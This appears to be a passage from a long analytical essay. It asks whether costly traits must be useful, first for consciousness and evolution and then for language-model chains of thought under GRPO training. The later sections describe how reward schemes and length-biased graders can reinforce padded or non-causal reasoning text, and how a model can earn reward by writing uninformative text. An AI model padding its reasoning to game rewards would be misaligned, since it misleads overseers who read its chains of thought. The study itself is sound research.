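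Anaesthesia gives a rough idea of how much the brain's energy use falls when consciousness disappears. *Baseline brain energy supports the state of consciousness* (Shulman, Hyder and Rothman, 2009) reports that the brain's consumption of glucose or oxygen drops by about 45%, which would be 9 watts for a 20-watt brain. The paper proposes that high energy use is a necessary property of the conscious state, and Bidner and Francois rely on its estimates when they say that experience takes a lot of energy. But anaesthesia removes much more than experience. Shulman and colleagues identify consciousness by the ability to respond meaningfully to stimuli, so the 45% includes whatever energy the brain was using to respond.

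Schölvinck and colleagues make a finer comparison. They used recordings from monkeys to estimate how much more energy a small area of cortex uses when an animal can perceive some feature of a stimulus than when it can't. In the visual task, the animal watches moving dots. Neurons in the area that analyses motion fire about 8 times a second in darkness and 20 times a second when the dots move at random. When 14% of the dots move in the same direction, the signals from these neurons are good enough to identify that direction 82% of the time. Neurons that prefer the direction speed up to about 25.5 and those that prefer the opposite direction slow down to about 18.5. The average across all directions is 21.4, a rise of 7% from 20. Since firing accounts for 50–75% of the energy used:

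change in energy ≈ (0.50 to 0.75) × 7% ≈ 3.5% to 5.3%

The same method gives these changes in local energy use for the three senses they studied:

| What becomes perceptible | At the threshold of perception | When perception is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Dots moving in a common direction | +3.5 to +5.3% | +7 to +10.6% |
| A difference between two vibrations on the skin | +0.29 to +0.43% | +0.6 to +0.9% |
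| A tone pattern splitting into two streams | −4 to −6% | −4.3 to −6.4% |

The last row concerns a repeating pattern of two tones, which sounds like one galloping rhythm if the tones are close in pitch and like two separate streams if they are further apart. The auditory cortex uses less energy when someone hears two streams than when they hear one. A change in what someone perceives can therefore come with either a small rise or a fall in energy use.

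These estimates assume that the neurons' inputs change in proportion to their outputs, and that results from monkeys apply to people. They also don't isolate the energy used by being conscious. Schölvinck and colleagues attribute the much larger rise from 8 to 20 to unconscious processing, but the random dots were easy to see, so the animal was presumably conscious of them. The calculation compares one conscious experience with another, and the anaesthesia study compares two brains doing very different amounts of work, so neither provides the missing term in the equation above.

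High energy use is also not enough for consciousness. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, all of which need energy, but Baars cites it as a structure that does not support conscious contents. During a generalised convulsive seizure, neurons across both hemispheres fire together and the brain uses more energy than usual, yet the person is unconscious. These cases are compatible with Shulman and colleagues' proposal that consciousness needs a lot of energy, but they make energy use a poor measure of consciousness.

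Complex partial seizures may reveal more about function. During these seizures, some patients can drive or play the piano, apparently without consciousness, but they perform only highly automatic actions and seem unable to form new plans. Zack Robinson and colleagues count this as tentative evidence that consciousness contributes something. They add that the seizure may disrupt both consciousness and planning without either loss causing the other.

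### Three ways experience could relate to energy

The argument might fail even with better measurements. Either experience is identical with some neural activity, or it is distinct from that activity and uses energy, or it is distinct and uses none.

If experience is identical with neural activity, the pain of a burn has all the effects of that activity, which may include pulling the hand away. Epiphenomenalism is then false, but it would be just as false if neurons used almost no energy. The brain's energy use also can't help to establish the identity, because the brain would use the same amount of energy if experience were a by-product that used none.

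If experience is distinct from brain activity and uses no energy, an animal with it needs the same amount of food as an otherwise identical animal without it. Natural selection therefore can't save energy by removing experience, and we can't infer from the brain's high energy use whether experience is useful.

If experience is distinct from brain activity and draws energy from the brain, it has a physical effect, because that energy is no longer available for anything else. This would refute epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects, without any appeal to evolution. But this effect may not be useful to the animal.

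Huxley's steam whistle belongs to this last case, which makes it an awkward illustration of his view. Blowing the whistle uses steam that could have gone to the engine, leaving slightly less to move the train. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, similarly note that the whistle may have a trivial influence on the train's motion because its sound dissipates energy. They suggest a shadow as a stronger example, since a shadow takes no energy from whatever casts it. The whistle shows that something can use fuel without helping to produce the outcome in question. Its steam use would be evidence of usefulness only if someone had been trying to save steam and could have removed the whistle without damaging the engine.

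The cost argument would be stronger if the brain contained circuits that only produce experience. Even if experience itself used no energy, selection could save energy by removing those circuits, so their survival would suggest that experience is useful. Bidner and Francois may have something like this in mind when they refer to "experience generating machinery", and Lacalli proposes that small groups of neurons generate individual sensations. However, an epiphenomenalist can say that experience comes from neurons that also control behaviour, and none of the measurements above identifies a circuit that only produces experience. The motion-sensitive neurons have another function, since their sensitivity closely matches how well monkeys judge the direction of the dots.

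A language model's written reasoning is closer to such a separate circuit than anything these studies have found in the brain. The model writes it with extra forward passes, and an experimenter can make the model answer without them and calculate how much computation that saves. The argument is therefore more likely to work for chains of thought than for consciousness, provided that training had some tendency to save that computation.

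## When selection removes a useless cost and when it does not

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a fish with two forms. The river form has normal eyes, while the cave form lives in permanent darkness and grows up blind. Because the two can still interbreed, biologists can study within one species what happens when an organ that uses a lot of energy stops being useful.

*The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) reports that in a 1-gram fish, the eyes and the optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes vision, account for 15% of the energy the fish uses at rest. At 8.5 grams the share falls to 5%, because the eyes and brain make up less of a larger body. The same team's earlier paper, *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), reports that river fish have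 a daily rhythm of energy use that continues even in constant darkness. Cave fish have lost this rhythm, which saves them 27% of their energy when each form lives in its natural light.

The presumption that traits that use a lot of energy are useful seems to work here. The eyes used a lot of energy, and they disappeared after they stopped being useful. If a cave fish keeps another organ that uses 15% of its energy, we have reason to suspect that the organ is useful. For example, according to *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes*, certain blind electric cave fish use up to a quarter of their energy to generate an electric field, which lets them sense their surroundings.

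### Whether energy explains the lost eyes

Biologists still disagree about why cave animals lost their eyes. In *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) review three explanations, only one of which depends on the energy that eyes use.

The simplest is that nothing protected them. In a river, a fish with a mutation that damages its eyes will probably leave fewer offspring. In a dark cave the mutation does no harm, so it can spread by chance. If *υ* is the rate of such mutations per generation, *N* the effective population size (explained below) and *t* the number of generations, the probability that a damaged version of a gene has replaced the working one is:

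P = 1 − (4*Nυ* + 1)e^(−*υt*)

Culver and colleagues give a mutation rate of about 1 in 100,000 and a population of around 200. The most thorough estimate they cite is that the cave and river forms separated at least 161,000 generations ago. These numbers make P about 0.8, so the fish could have lost their eyes even if eyes put them at no disadvantage.

However, this calculation leaves out the sighted fish that keep arriving from the rivers. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, built a model with mutation, immigration and selection. They express selection as a coefficient *s*, the fractional difference in fitness between two types, so an *s* of 0.005 in favour of blindness means that blind fish leave 1,005 offspring for every 1,000 that sighted fish leave. Without selection, blindness takes over in the model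 only if immigrants are rarer than new mutations. They estimate that *s* had to be at least 0.005 for this species, and perhaps as high as 0.5. This is good evidence that selection favoured something about the blind fish, but it doesn't identify what was favoured.

Cave fish may have lost their eyes because this saved energy or because it came with better feeding. A gene called *sonic hedgehog* is more active in cave fish embryos, and experiments that change its activity affect the eyes, the jaws and the number of taste buds together. Selection for finding food in the dark might therefore have shrunk the eyes as a side effect. Saving energy would also have mattered more if the fish were short of food. Charles Breder, who spent years observing them, doubted that they were, although conditions may have been different when the fish first entered the caves. The case for energy saving is weaker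 still for the electric fish, because a fish that can sustain an electric field that uses so much energy is presumably finding enough to eat.

The cave fish are evidence that useless organs tend to disappear, but not that selection removes every trait that wastes energy. Selection acts against such a trait only if the waste reduces survival or reproduction, and it may not when food is plentiful.

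### Costs that come with a benefit

The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on arches, and putting a dome on arches always leaves tapering spaces between them, called spandrels. Artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces for the pictures. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) uses this example to criticise biologists who divide an organism into separate traits and then invent an adaptive story for each one.

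A spandrel costs the builder little or nothing extra. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, chose an example in which the by-product is a burden. A polar bear's thick coat is warm, which helps it survive, and heavy, which does not. Selection favoured the coat because the benefit of the warmth was greater than the cost of the weight:

net benefit = benefit of warmth − cost of weight > 0

We can infer that a heavy coat as a whole is worth having because bears still have one, but not that its weight is useful, however much energy the bear spends carrying it. Jackson used the coat to illustrate the epiphenomenalist's reply that experience, like the coat's weight, is a by-product of something useful.

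The eye's blind spot is a similar case. The nerve fibres of the human retina run along its inner surface and leave through a hole, where the eye can detect nothing. The blind spot has no use of its own, but an eye wired this way must have one.

Cave fish embryos still begin to build eyes, but then the cells die and the structure disappears. The biologist Misty Riddle suggests in Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes* that this apparently wasteful step may be unavoidable, because the early eye and the early brain develop together. A mutation that prevented the eye from forming at all might also damage the brain.

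Selection can remove a useless cost only if variants can arise that keep the benefit without it. Zack Robinson, Maley and Piccinini illustrate this in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* with an imaginary species whose horns are useful but bright white, which attracts predators. If the animals can grow horns of another colour, selection should eventually remove the white. Otherwise, the white will last as long as the horns are worth having. An observer who sees only white-horned animals cannot tell whether the white is useful or unavoidable.

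The cave fish may also have had a side effect that selection could remove. River fish use their eyes to match their colour to the background. When a fish loses its sight, its pituitary gland releases a pigment hormone constantly and the fish darkens. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* proposes that the first blind cave fish were therefore darker than their ancestors, and that selection then favoured fish that wasted less energy on pigment. Cave fish today are pale. The proposal is partly speculative because it relies on hybrids of river and cave fish, but a blind fish can at least lose its pigment without harm.

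### Costs too small for selection to remove

Even when a useless cost is separable, it may be too small for selection to remove reliably. Some animals leave more offspring than others purely by luck, and biologists call the resulting random changes in a population *genetic drift*. The smaller the population, the more easily luck outweighs a slight disadvantage. For organisms with two copies of each gene, *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022) puts the boundary between drift and effective selection at about 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. Selection reliably removes a trait only if its disadvantage *s* is well above this value.

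*N*ₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as it has in the real one. It is usually far smaller than the number of living individuals. In some vertebrates, including humans for much of their history, it has been around 10,000, while many invertebrates have values near 1,000,000. Suppose a useless trait has a disadvantage of 0.00001, or one offspring in 100,000:

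*N*ₑ = 10,000: 1/(2 × 10,000) = 0.00005, so *s* is below the threshold

*N*ₑ = 1,000,000: 1/(2 × 1,000,000) = 0.0000005, so *s* is 20 times the threshold

The same trait at the same cost can therefore persist in one species and disappear from another. The change is gradual. A standard formula in population genetics gives the chance that a slightly harmful new variant takes over the population, compared with the chance for a harmless one:

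relative chance = 4*N*ₑ*s* / (e^(4*N*ₑ*s*) − 1)

This is 0.81 in the smaller population, so selection barely slows the harmful variant. In the larger population, it is less than one in a million billion.

To apply this to energy, we need to convert a cost into a disadvantage. A cell that carries a useless feature needs longer to gather the energy for dividing, and *The Costs of Cellular Features* derives a simple approximation:

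*s* ≈ 0.69 × (energy spent on the feature / total energy budget of the cell)

So selection depends on the feature's share of the energy budget. The table shows how this applies to useless DNA. It gives energy in molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, and a "letter" of DNA is one pair of bases.

| | Bacterium | Cell of a multicellular animal |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost of one extra letter | about 100 ATP | about 580 ATP |
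| Share of the cell's energy budget | 3 × 10^−9 | 10^−11 |
| Typical effective population size | 10^8 | 10^4 to 10^6 |
| Smallest insertion that selection can remove because of its energy cost | about 10 letters | very roughly 50,000 to 5 million letters |

An extra letter of DNA takes nearly six times as much energy in the animal cell as in a bacterium, but the animal cell is so large that the letter's share of its energy budget is about 300 times smaller. Animals also have much smaller effective populations. If energy is the only consideration, an animal can therefore accumulate long stretches of useless DNA that selection would quickly remove from a bacterium.

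Real genomes fit this pattern. In most bacteria, less than 5% of the DNA lies between genes, whereas in many animals and plants, less than 5% of the DNA codes for proteins, and much of the rest consists of sequences that copy themselves around the genome. Biologists have argued for decades over how much of it is *junk*, meaning DNA with no function. Someone who thinks it has a function might argue that an organism would not copy all this material at every cell division for nothing. Lynch and Marinov's *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015) discusses the opposing idea that genomes grow passively where small populations make selection weak. Its energy measurements support this idea by showing that a piece of DNA uses a smaller share of the cell's energy budget in larger cells.

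Useless DNA can still place a considerable burden on a cell, because thousands of insertions can accumulate when each has too small an effect for selection to remove it. The size of a burden is therefore weak evidence of usefulness if the burden built up in small pieces.

None of this proves that any particular stretch of DNA is junk. Some DNA that does not code for proteins controls when genes are active. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the debate, notes that these control sequences stay similar across rodent species, which have fairly large effective populations, but decay quickly in primates, which have small ones. Weak selection, which can leave useless DNA in place, can therefore also fail to preserve useful DNA. Extra DNA also gives harmful mutations more places to occur, a disadvantage that the energy figures do not include.

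There is good evidence that selection acts on tiny differences in energy use in large populations. Making an amino acid takes a cell between 12 ATP (glycine) and 71 ATP (tryptophan). If selection can save this energy, the proteins that a cell makes in the largest quantities should contain amino acids that take less energy to make. In two species of bacteria, the amino acids in these proteins take nearly 10% less energy on average, but the difference is only about 1% in yeast and 3% in a flour beetle. Selection can still act on larger differences in yeast. According to *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, duplicating any yeast gene and doubling its output uses enough extra energy for selection to act on.

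These formulas describe dividing cells and apply only loosely to whole animals. Applied to a human body that uses 100 watts, with an effective population of 10,000, they imply that a useless brain circuit could persist if it used less than about 7 milliwatts. The whole brain uses nearly three thousand times as much, which is enough for selection to act on, so the argument from the energy use of consciousness does not fail on that point. But if experience adds only a few milliwatts, or nothing, to what the neurons use, selection might not remove it.

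### Leftovers, emergencies and ornaments

Selection also takes time. If a variant without the useless trait has an advantage *s*, it takes about 9.2/*s* generations to go from 1% of the gene copies in a population to 99%. For an advantage of 0.01 this is about 920 generations, but for 0.00001 it is about 920,000, even in a population large enough for selection to work reliably. Until then, many animals will carry a useless trait that puts them at a disadvantage. Thomas Poulson, who studied a family of North American cave fish, treated partly degenerate eyes as traits that selection was still removing. Culver and colleagues describe how he used the state of the eyes as a clock, assuming that species with smaller eyes had lived in caves for longer.

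Other traits look useless because nobody has observed them in the conditions where they help. In *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, Price, Wetmore and colleagues grew the bacterium *E. coli* on glucose and a few simple nutrients, and disabled most of its genes one at a time to test the effect of each. Genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of the protein the bacteria made. Disabling a gene may have no effect if another gene can do the same job, and correcting for this lowered the figure to about 22%. The researchers attribute most of the remainder to genes that are useful in other conditions.

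A trait can work as insurance. Suppose it reduces fitness by 0.1% in every generation but prevents a 20% loss in a drought that comes once in a hundred generations. Its average benefit is 0.2%, which exceeds the 0.1% reduction, so selection will tend to keep it. A test in a generation without a drought would correctly find only the reduction. Here the presumption that a trait that reduces fitness must also be useful is correct, but we cannot infer from it that the trait is doing anything on a given occasion.

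An ornament may even be useful partly because it takes so much energy to produce. According to the handicap principle, a peacock's enormous tail impresses females because a weak male could not grow it. A tail that took less energy would be less convincing, so selection does not favour saving the energy. The ornithologist Richard Prum argues instead that female tastes and male displays evolve together, and that the displays need not indicate anything about the male's quality. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) applies his explanation to the dances of manakins and the structures that bowerbirds build.

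In both accounts, the display makes up for its burden on the male by influencing a mate. It doesn't help him find food or escape predators, so someone who assumed that every burdensome trait must help an animal survive would correctly infer that the display has a use but misidentify that use.

### The by-product or accident view of consciousness

Zack Robinson, Maley and Piccinini apply several of these exceptions to consciousness. Their *by-product or accident view* is that complex brains evolved because they were useful, and consciousness either came with them or spread by chance. They want biologists to take this view seriously as an alternative to the idea that consciousness is an adaptation, but they don't claim to have established it.

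Their main reason is that selection acts on what an animal does. If two animals search for food in exactly the same way, selection favors neither, even if their brains use different algorithms to decide where to go. In the same way, they argue, if one animal does something consciously and another does the same thing unconsciously, selection cannot favor either.

They note in a footnote that one algorithm might use more energy, in which case selection would favour the other. Their argument therefore assumes that the algorithms are equivalent in every respect that matters to selection, including energy. This is a substantial assumption in a debate about traits that use a lot of energy. If consciousness used significant extra energy, and an equally capable unconscious brain could have evolved, selection should have favoured the unconscious brain. The view that consciousness is a by-product or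 accident therefore holds only if consciousness uses little extra energy or is inseparable from something useful.

The two halves of the view also allow for disadvantages of different sizes. Drift can spread a trait through a population by luck, and Robinson, Maley and Piccinini give blood types and eye colours as examples. But drift is unlikely to spread a trait whose disadvantage is far above the threshold, so consciousness could be an accident only if its disadvantage were very small. A by-product can have a much larger disadvantage, as long as the benefit of the trait it comes with outweighs the combined disadvantages of both.

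The by-product or accident view is also weaker than epiphenomenalism, which holds that consciousness has no effects. An epiphenomenalist has to accept the by-product or accident view, since something without effects cannot be an adaptation. But someone who accepts that view can still believe that consciousness has effects, because a trait can have effects without having a biological function. The colour of the human cortex, for example, determines which light the cortex reflects but has no biological function. Consciousness might likewise affect behaviour in ways that make no difference to survival.

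Adaptationists find by-product explanations too convenient, because anyone who cannot think of a use for a trait can call it a by-product. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) assumes that a faculty as surprising as consciousness "can hardly be a mere byproduct of brain complexity", and proposes that it gives animals a sense of self. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues more cautiously adopt the idea that consciousness has a function as a working hypothesis, because it leads to testable predictions.

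In reply, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini offer three criteria for calling something a by-product. It must not be harmful overall, unless it comes unavoidably with something whose benefits outweigh the harm. There must be no obvious account of both how it is useful and how selection produced it. Finally, there should be at least a hypothesis about what it is a by-product of.

The second criterion is weak because it depends on what biologists know at the time. For example, they once thought the inward wiring of the retina was an unfortunate accident, but many now think it lets certain light-sensitive cells, which control the pupil and the body's daily rhythm, receive the light they need. The third criterion is more useful, but the hypothesis about consciousness is only that a sufficiently complex brain produces it as a matter of natural law, and nobody has a test for that.

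Research on cave fish shows what better evidence would look like. Many cave populations are albino, in several of them because of a change in a gene called *oca2*. When researchers broke this gene in river fish, the fish lost their dark pigment and also slept less than their siblings. A single change can therefore produce both traits, so paleness could have spread as a by-product of selection for less sleep. Nobody has shown that sleeping less helps a fish in a cave, but researchers established the link between the two traits by experiment, rather than inferring it from a failure to think of a use for being pale.

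The disagreement is partly about who has to provide such evidence. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Owen Flanagan hold that selection should be the starting assumption for consciousness because it appears well adapted. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* recommends the opposite for evolution in general, that biologists should assume no selection unless the evidence requires it. Using one rule for every trait seems a mistake. Selection on energy is too weak to support any presumption that a few thousand letters of DNA in a large animal are useful. It does support a strong presumption that an organ is useful if the organ uses 15% of a hungry animal's energy and the animal could easily lose it.

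### When to presume that a costly trait is useful

A costly trait probably has some use if all of the following are true:

1. The cost reduces survival or reproduction, as it will if energy is scarce.
2. The disadvantage is well above 1/(2*N*ₑ), both for the trait as a whole and for the steps by which it could grow or shrink.
3. Variants can arise that lack the trait but keep whatever benefits come with it.
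4. Selection has had enough time to spread those variants since the trait was last useful.

To conclude that the trait has one particular use, we also have to rule out other uses that could explain why selection hasn't removed it, such as impressing a mate or surviving a rare emergency.

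## Checking whether training made the model pay for its tokens

The argument from energy failed for consciousness partly because nobody can measure what an experience adds to the brain's energy use. An experimenter can measure the computation that reasoning tokens add, and can also remove the tokens. The network also takes these tokens as input, so the text has an obvious way to affect the answer. Epiphenomenalists deny that experience can affect the brain in any such way.

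Training could also remove useless reasoning without damaging anything else. When a model answers the same problem several times, its chains of thought vary in length, so there are nearly always shorter ones to favour. Polar bears are different, because none has a warm coat that weighs nothing. The inference from heavy computation therefore passes the first check. The next check is whether anything in training favours the shorter chains of thought.

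### Who pays for a token

The company's bill for chips and electricity is not part of the model's reward unless someone puts it there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used about the simplest reward possible:

reward = 1 if the response contains the correct final answer

reward = 0 otherwise

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer after 20,000 tokens of reasoning gets the same reward as one after 200, so the reward gives the model no reason to drop unnecessary tokens. A company can add a length penalty or abandon a model that is too expensive to run, but anyone who infers from the amount of computation that the reasoning drives the outputs has to show that the company did one of these.

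Training does usually limit length in one way, by stopping generation at a maximum number of tokens. A response that reaches the maximum before giving its final answer receives no reward. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a maximum of 8,192 tokens. Before this training, limiting the model to 8,192 tokens on a competition mathematics test lowered its score from 55.3% to 39.3%. Afterwards, the same limit lowered it only from 54.4% to 51.7%. The model had evidently learned to finish more of its work within the limit, and its score when allowed more tokens had hardly changed.

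So training can shorten reasoning when length affects the reward. But a maximum length of this kind doesn't affect responses well below it, so a correct response of 7,000 tokens would have received the same reward as one of 700.

### How GRPO turns a reward into training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which many other developers have since adopted. It works as follows:

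1. The model writes a group of responses to one problem, each with its own chain of thought and final answer.
2. A program scores each response, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group to get the response's *advantage*: (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It assigns this advantage to every token in the response and divides by the number of tokens in the response.
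5. It adjusts the network so that tokens with a positive value become more likely in that context and tokens with a negative value become less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and four are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

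If all eight are correct, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common. When Mu and colleagues generated eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets, only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers.

Reasoning is probably least necessary on problems that a model always gets right, but on those problems GRPO with a reward for correctness alone would favour neither a 90-token response nor a 900-token one. Any pressure to be brief on easy problems would have to carry over from harder ones.

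### Why GRPO discourages long wrong answers less

Dividing by length in step 4 looks like harmless bookkeeping, but it changes how strongly the algorithm pushes on each token:

| Response | Advantage | Length in tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Correct, long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

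The short response gets stronger encouragement when both are correct, and the long one gets only a tenth as much discouragement per token when both are wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. A model that often fails could learn to write longer responses even if the extra text never helped it solve anything.

They examined five open-source programs for training with PPO, an older method, and found the same division in all of them, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, in which every text fills a window of the same fixed length, so the division makes no difference. If so, some of the length of today's reasoning may be an unintended result of how the training code was written.

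How much this bias contributes is uncertain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because the effects of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance within each update. The paper finds a larger effect in a variant called GSPO, where correct responses dominate the updates and dividing by response length makes responses shorter.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) measured how response lengths changed during training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, a small model's wrong responses became shorter at first and then much longer, while its correct responses grew slightly. Response lengths stayed about the same under a simpler method that only made the tokens of correct responses more likely. The growth returned when training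 also made the tokens of wrong responses less likely.

This suggests that learning from wrong responses causes much of the lengthening, as we would expect from the bias. But the version that ignored wrong responses also solved fewer puzzles (53.6% versus 65.9%), so it may have lost something useful along with the extra length.

### Removing the bias

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to problems the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. In the example above, the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5. If the constant is 1,000, every token in a wrong response gets −0.0005, however long the response is.

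When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on competition mathematics problems with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Training the same model with Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong responses substantially shorter on the test problems, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the text that GRPO had encouraged was therefore unnecessary for getting the right answers. This is direct evidence against the assumption that training removes whatever earns no reward.

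However, responses still grew under Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. It also doesn't easily explain why R1-Zero's correct responses grew longer. On 500 mathematics problems, correct responses averaged 621 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and 4,965 for R1-Zero. Wrong responses grew by about the same factor, from 1,039 to 8,206. The bias favours shorter correct responses, so it could have made them eight times longer only indirectly, perhaps because a model can't yet predict, when it starts writing, whether its response will be correct.

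Removing the bias also doesn't put a price on length. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, worked out what remains. They used a version of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which removes the bias in a similar way. A response ends when the model produces an end marker, so a response of 1,000 tokens contains 999 decisions to continue and one to stop. When they added up the pushes on all these decisions, they got:

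pressure towards length = *N* × *σ* × (*L*correct − *L*wrong)

Here *N* is the number of responses in the group, *σ* is the standard deviation of their scores, and the two *L*s are the average lengths of the correct and wrong responses. The model learns to write more if its correct responses to a problem are longer than its wrong ones, and less if they are shorter. Han and colleagues conclude that a model cannot raise its reward by writing more unless longer responses are correct more often.

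That is reassuring about deliberate padding, but if a model adds 500 useless tokens to every response, the formula creates no pressure to remove them, because the difference between the two averages stays the same. When correct responses happen to be longer, the algorithm responds to that correlation whether or not the extra length caused the success.

A model can keep writing extra tokens after training even when they lower its accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with neither GRPO's length bias nor a length penalty. It wrote over 12,000 tokens per problem on a competition test and got 19.5% right. A version trained with a length penalty wrote about 6,600 tokens per problem and got 24.7% right.

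But when Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem, they found that the most common answer was correct more often as reasoning got longer, even where the average response got no better or got worse. The extra text seems to have improved the model's most common answer while making individual answers vary more. For a smaller model in the same study, training without a penalty did about as well as the best version with one. So we can't infer from the length of a model's reasoning that training found the length that works best, but we also can't assume that the excess does nothing.

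### One reward shared by every sentence

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it treats the step that solved the problem the same as a remark that contributed nothing. Han and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model had to count the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. The model allowed five choices for an even first digit and four for an odd one, when there are actually four even choices (the first digit can't be zero) and five odd ones. The errors cancelled out, and it reached the correct answer, 450. It then checked the result by another method, got 400, and answered 450 anyway.

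Rewarding the final answer would reinforce all of this text, including the errors and a check that plainly didn't change the answer. If responses like this became more common, a reader might take the checking as a sign of careful reasoning.

Over many responses, though, shared credit has a weaker effect than this example suggests. Suppose that four of eight equally long responses are correct, and that some of them contain the useless sentence "Let me think about this carefully." If it appears in two correct responses and two wrong ones, the pushes cancel. If it appears in three correct responses and one wrong one, the net push is positive:

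3 × (+1) + 1 × (−1) = +2

The imbalance might be due to chance, which has a larger effect in small groups. Or the sentence might tend to come before a useful step, and training would reinforce it along with that step. The sentence doesn't have to help in either case. If it is equally common in right and wrong responses, training has no systematic tendency to remove it.

Assigning reward more precisely within a response can increase padding. In Han and colleagues' method, a second model finds the first mistake in each wrong response, and the algorithm treats the text before the mistake more leniently. When they rewarded that text as fully as a correct response, the average length rose from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. They suggest that the model could earn more reward by writing more correct but uninformative text before it reached the hard part of the problem.

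### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Reasoning models often write phrases that question their earlier steps, such as "wait" or "let me check again". These phrases became more common in R1-Zero during training, and many people took this as evidence that the model had learned a useful skill through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek called one case an "aha moment".

Liu and colleagues tested whether the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already reflected on its own work. They gave it the 500 mathematics problems, then searched its responses for keywords that suggest self-reflection and had another language model read them. They found that it did. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, for example, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. It presumably picked up such phrases from the human text it was trained on.

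The presence of self-reflection in a reasoning model therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning selected it because it was useful. R1-Zero's more frequent reflection is better evidence, but shared credit could also have contributed to that. Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts, generated 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

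This comparison is only observational. If a model tends to reflect after it has gone wrong, its reflective responses will include more of its difficult attempts, and reflection will look less useful than it is. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection may have helped the model explore during training. Testing whether a particular "wait" matters requires removing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

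### Graders that prefer longer answers

Many tasks have no final answer that a program can check. For these, developers often score answers with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or use another language model as a judge. If the grader gives longer answers higher scores even when they are no better, the model being trained gets more reward by writing more.

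Human preferences are one source of this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among those that annotators choose, which may lead reward models to treat length as a sign of quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that grade medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher on one set of questions. That figure comes from comparing answers to the same question graded by the same judge, but longer medical answers may contain more useful information.

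Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate length from content by pairing answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, which a fair judge should have called a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. These are older models, but they differ enough that it is hard to generalise about judges.

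Reward models also vary in how they treat length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how often five reward models ranked a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one, before and after lengthening the correct answer from about 171 words to 477. An older model did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but often chose the correct one when it was wordy. By contrast, several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to counter the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

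A length preference can therefore reward useless text or penalize useful text, depending on the grader. It directly affects the chain of thought only if the grader is shown the chain of thought. If the grader is shown only the final answer, its preference is a reason to expect long answers but is little evidence about the reasoning before them.

### Layers that run whether or not they help

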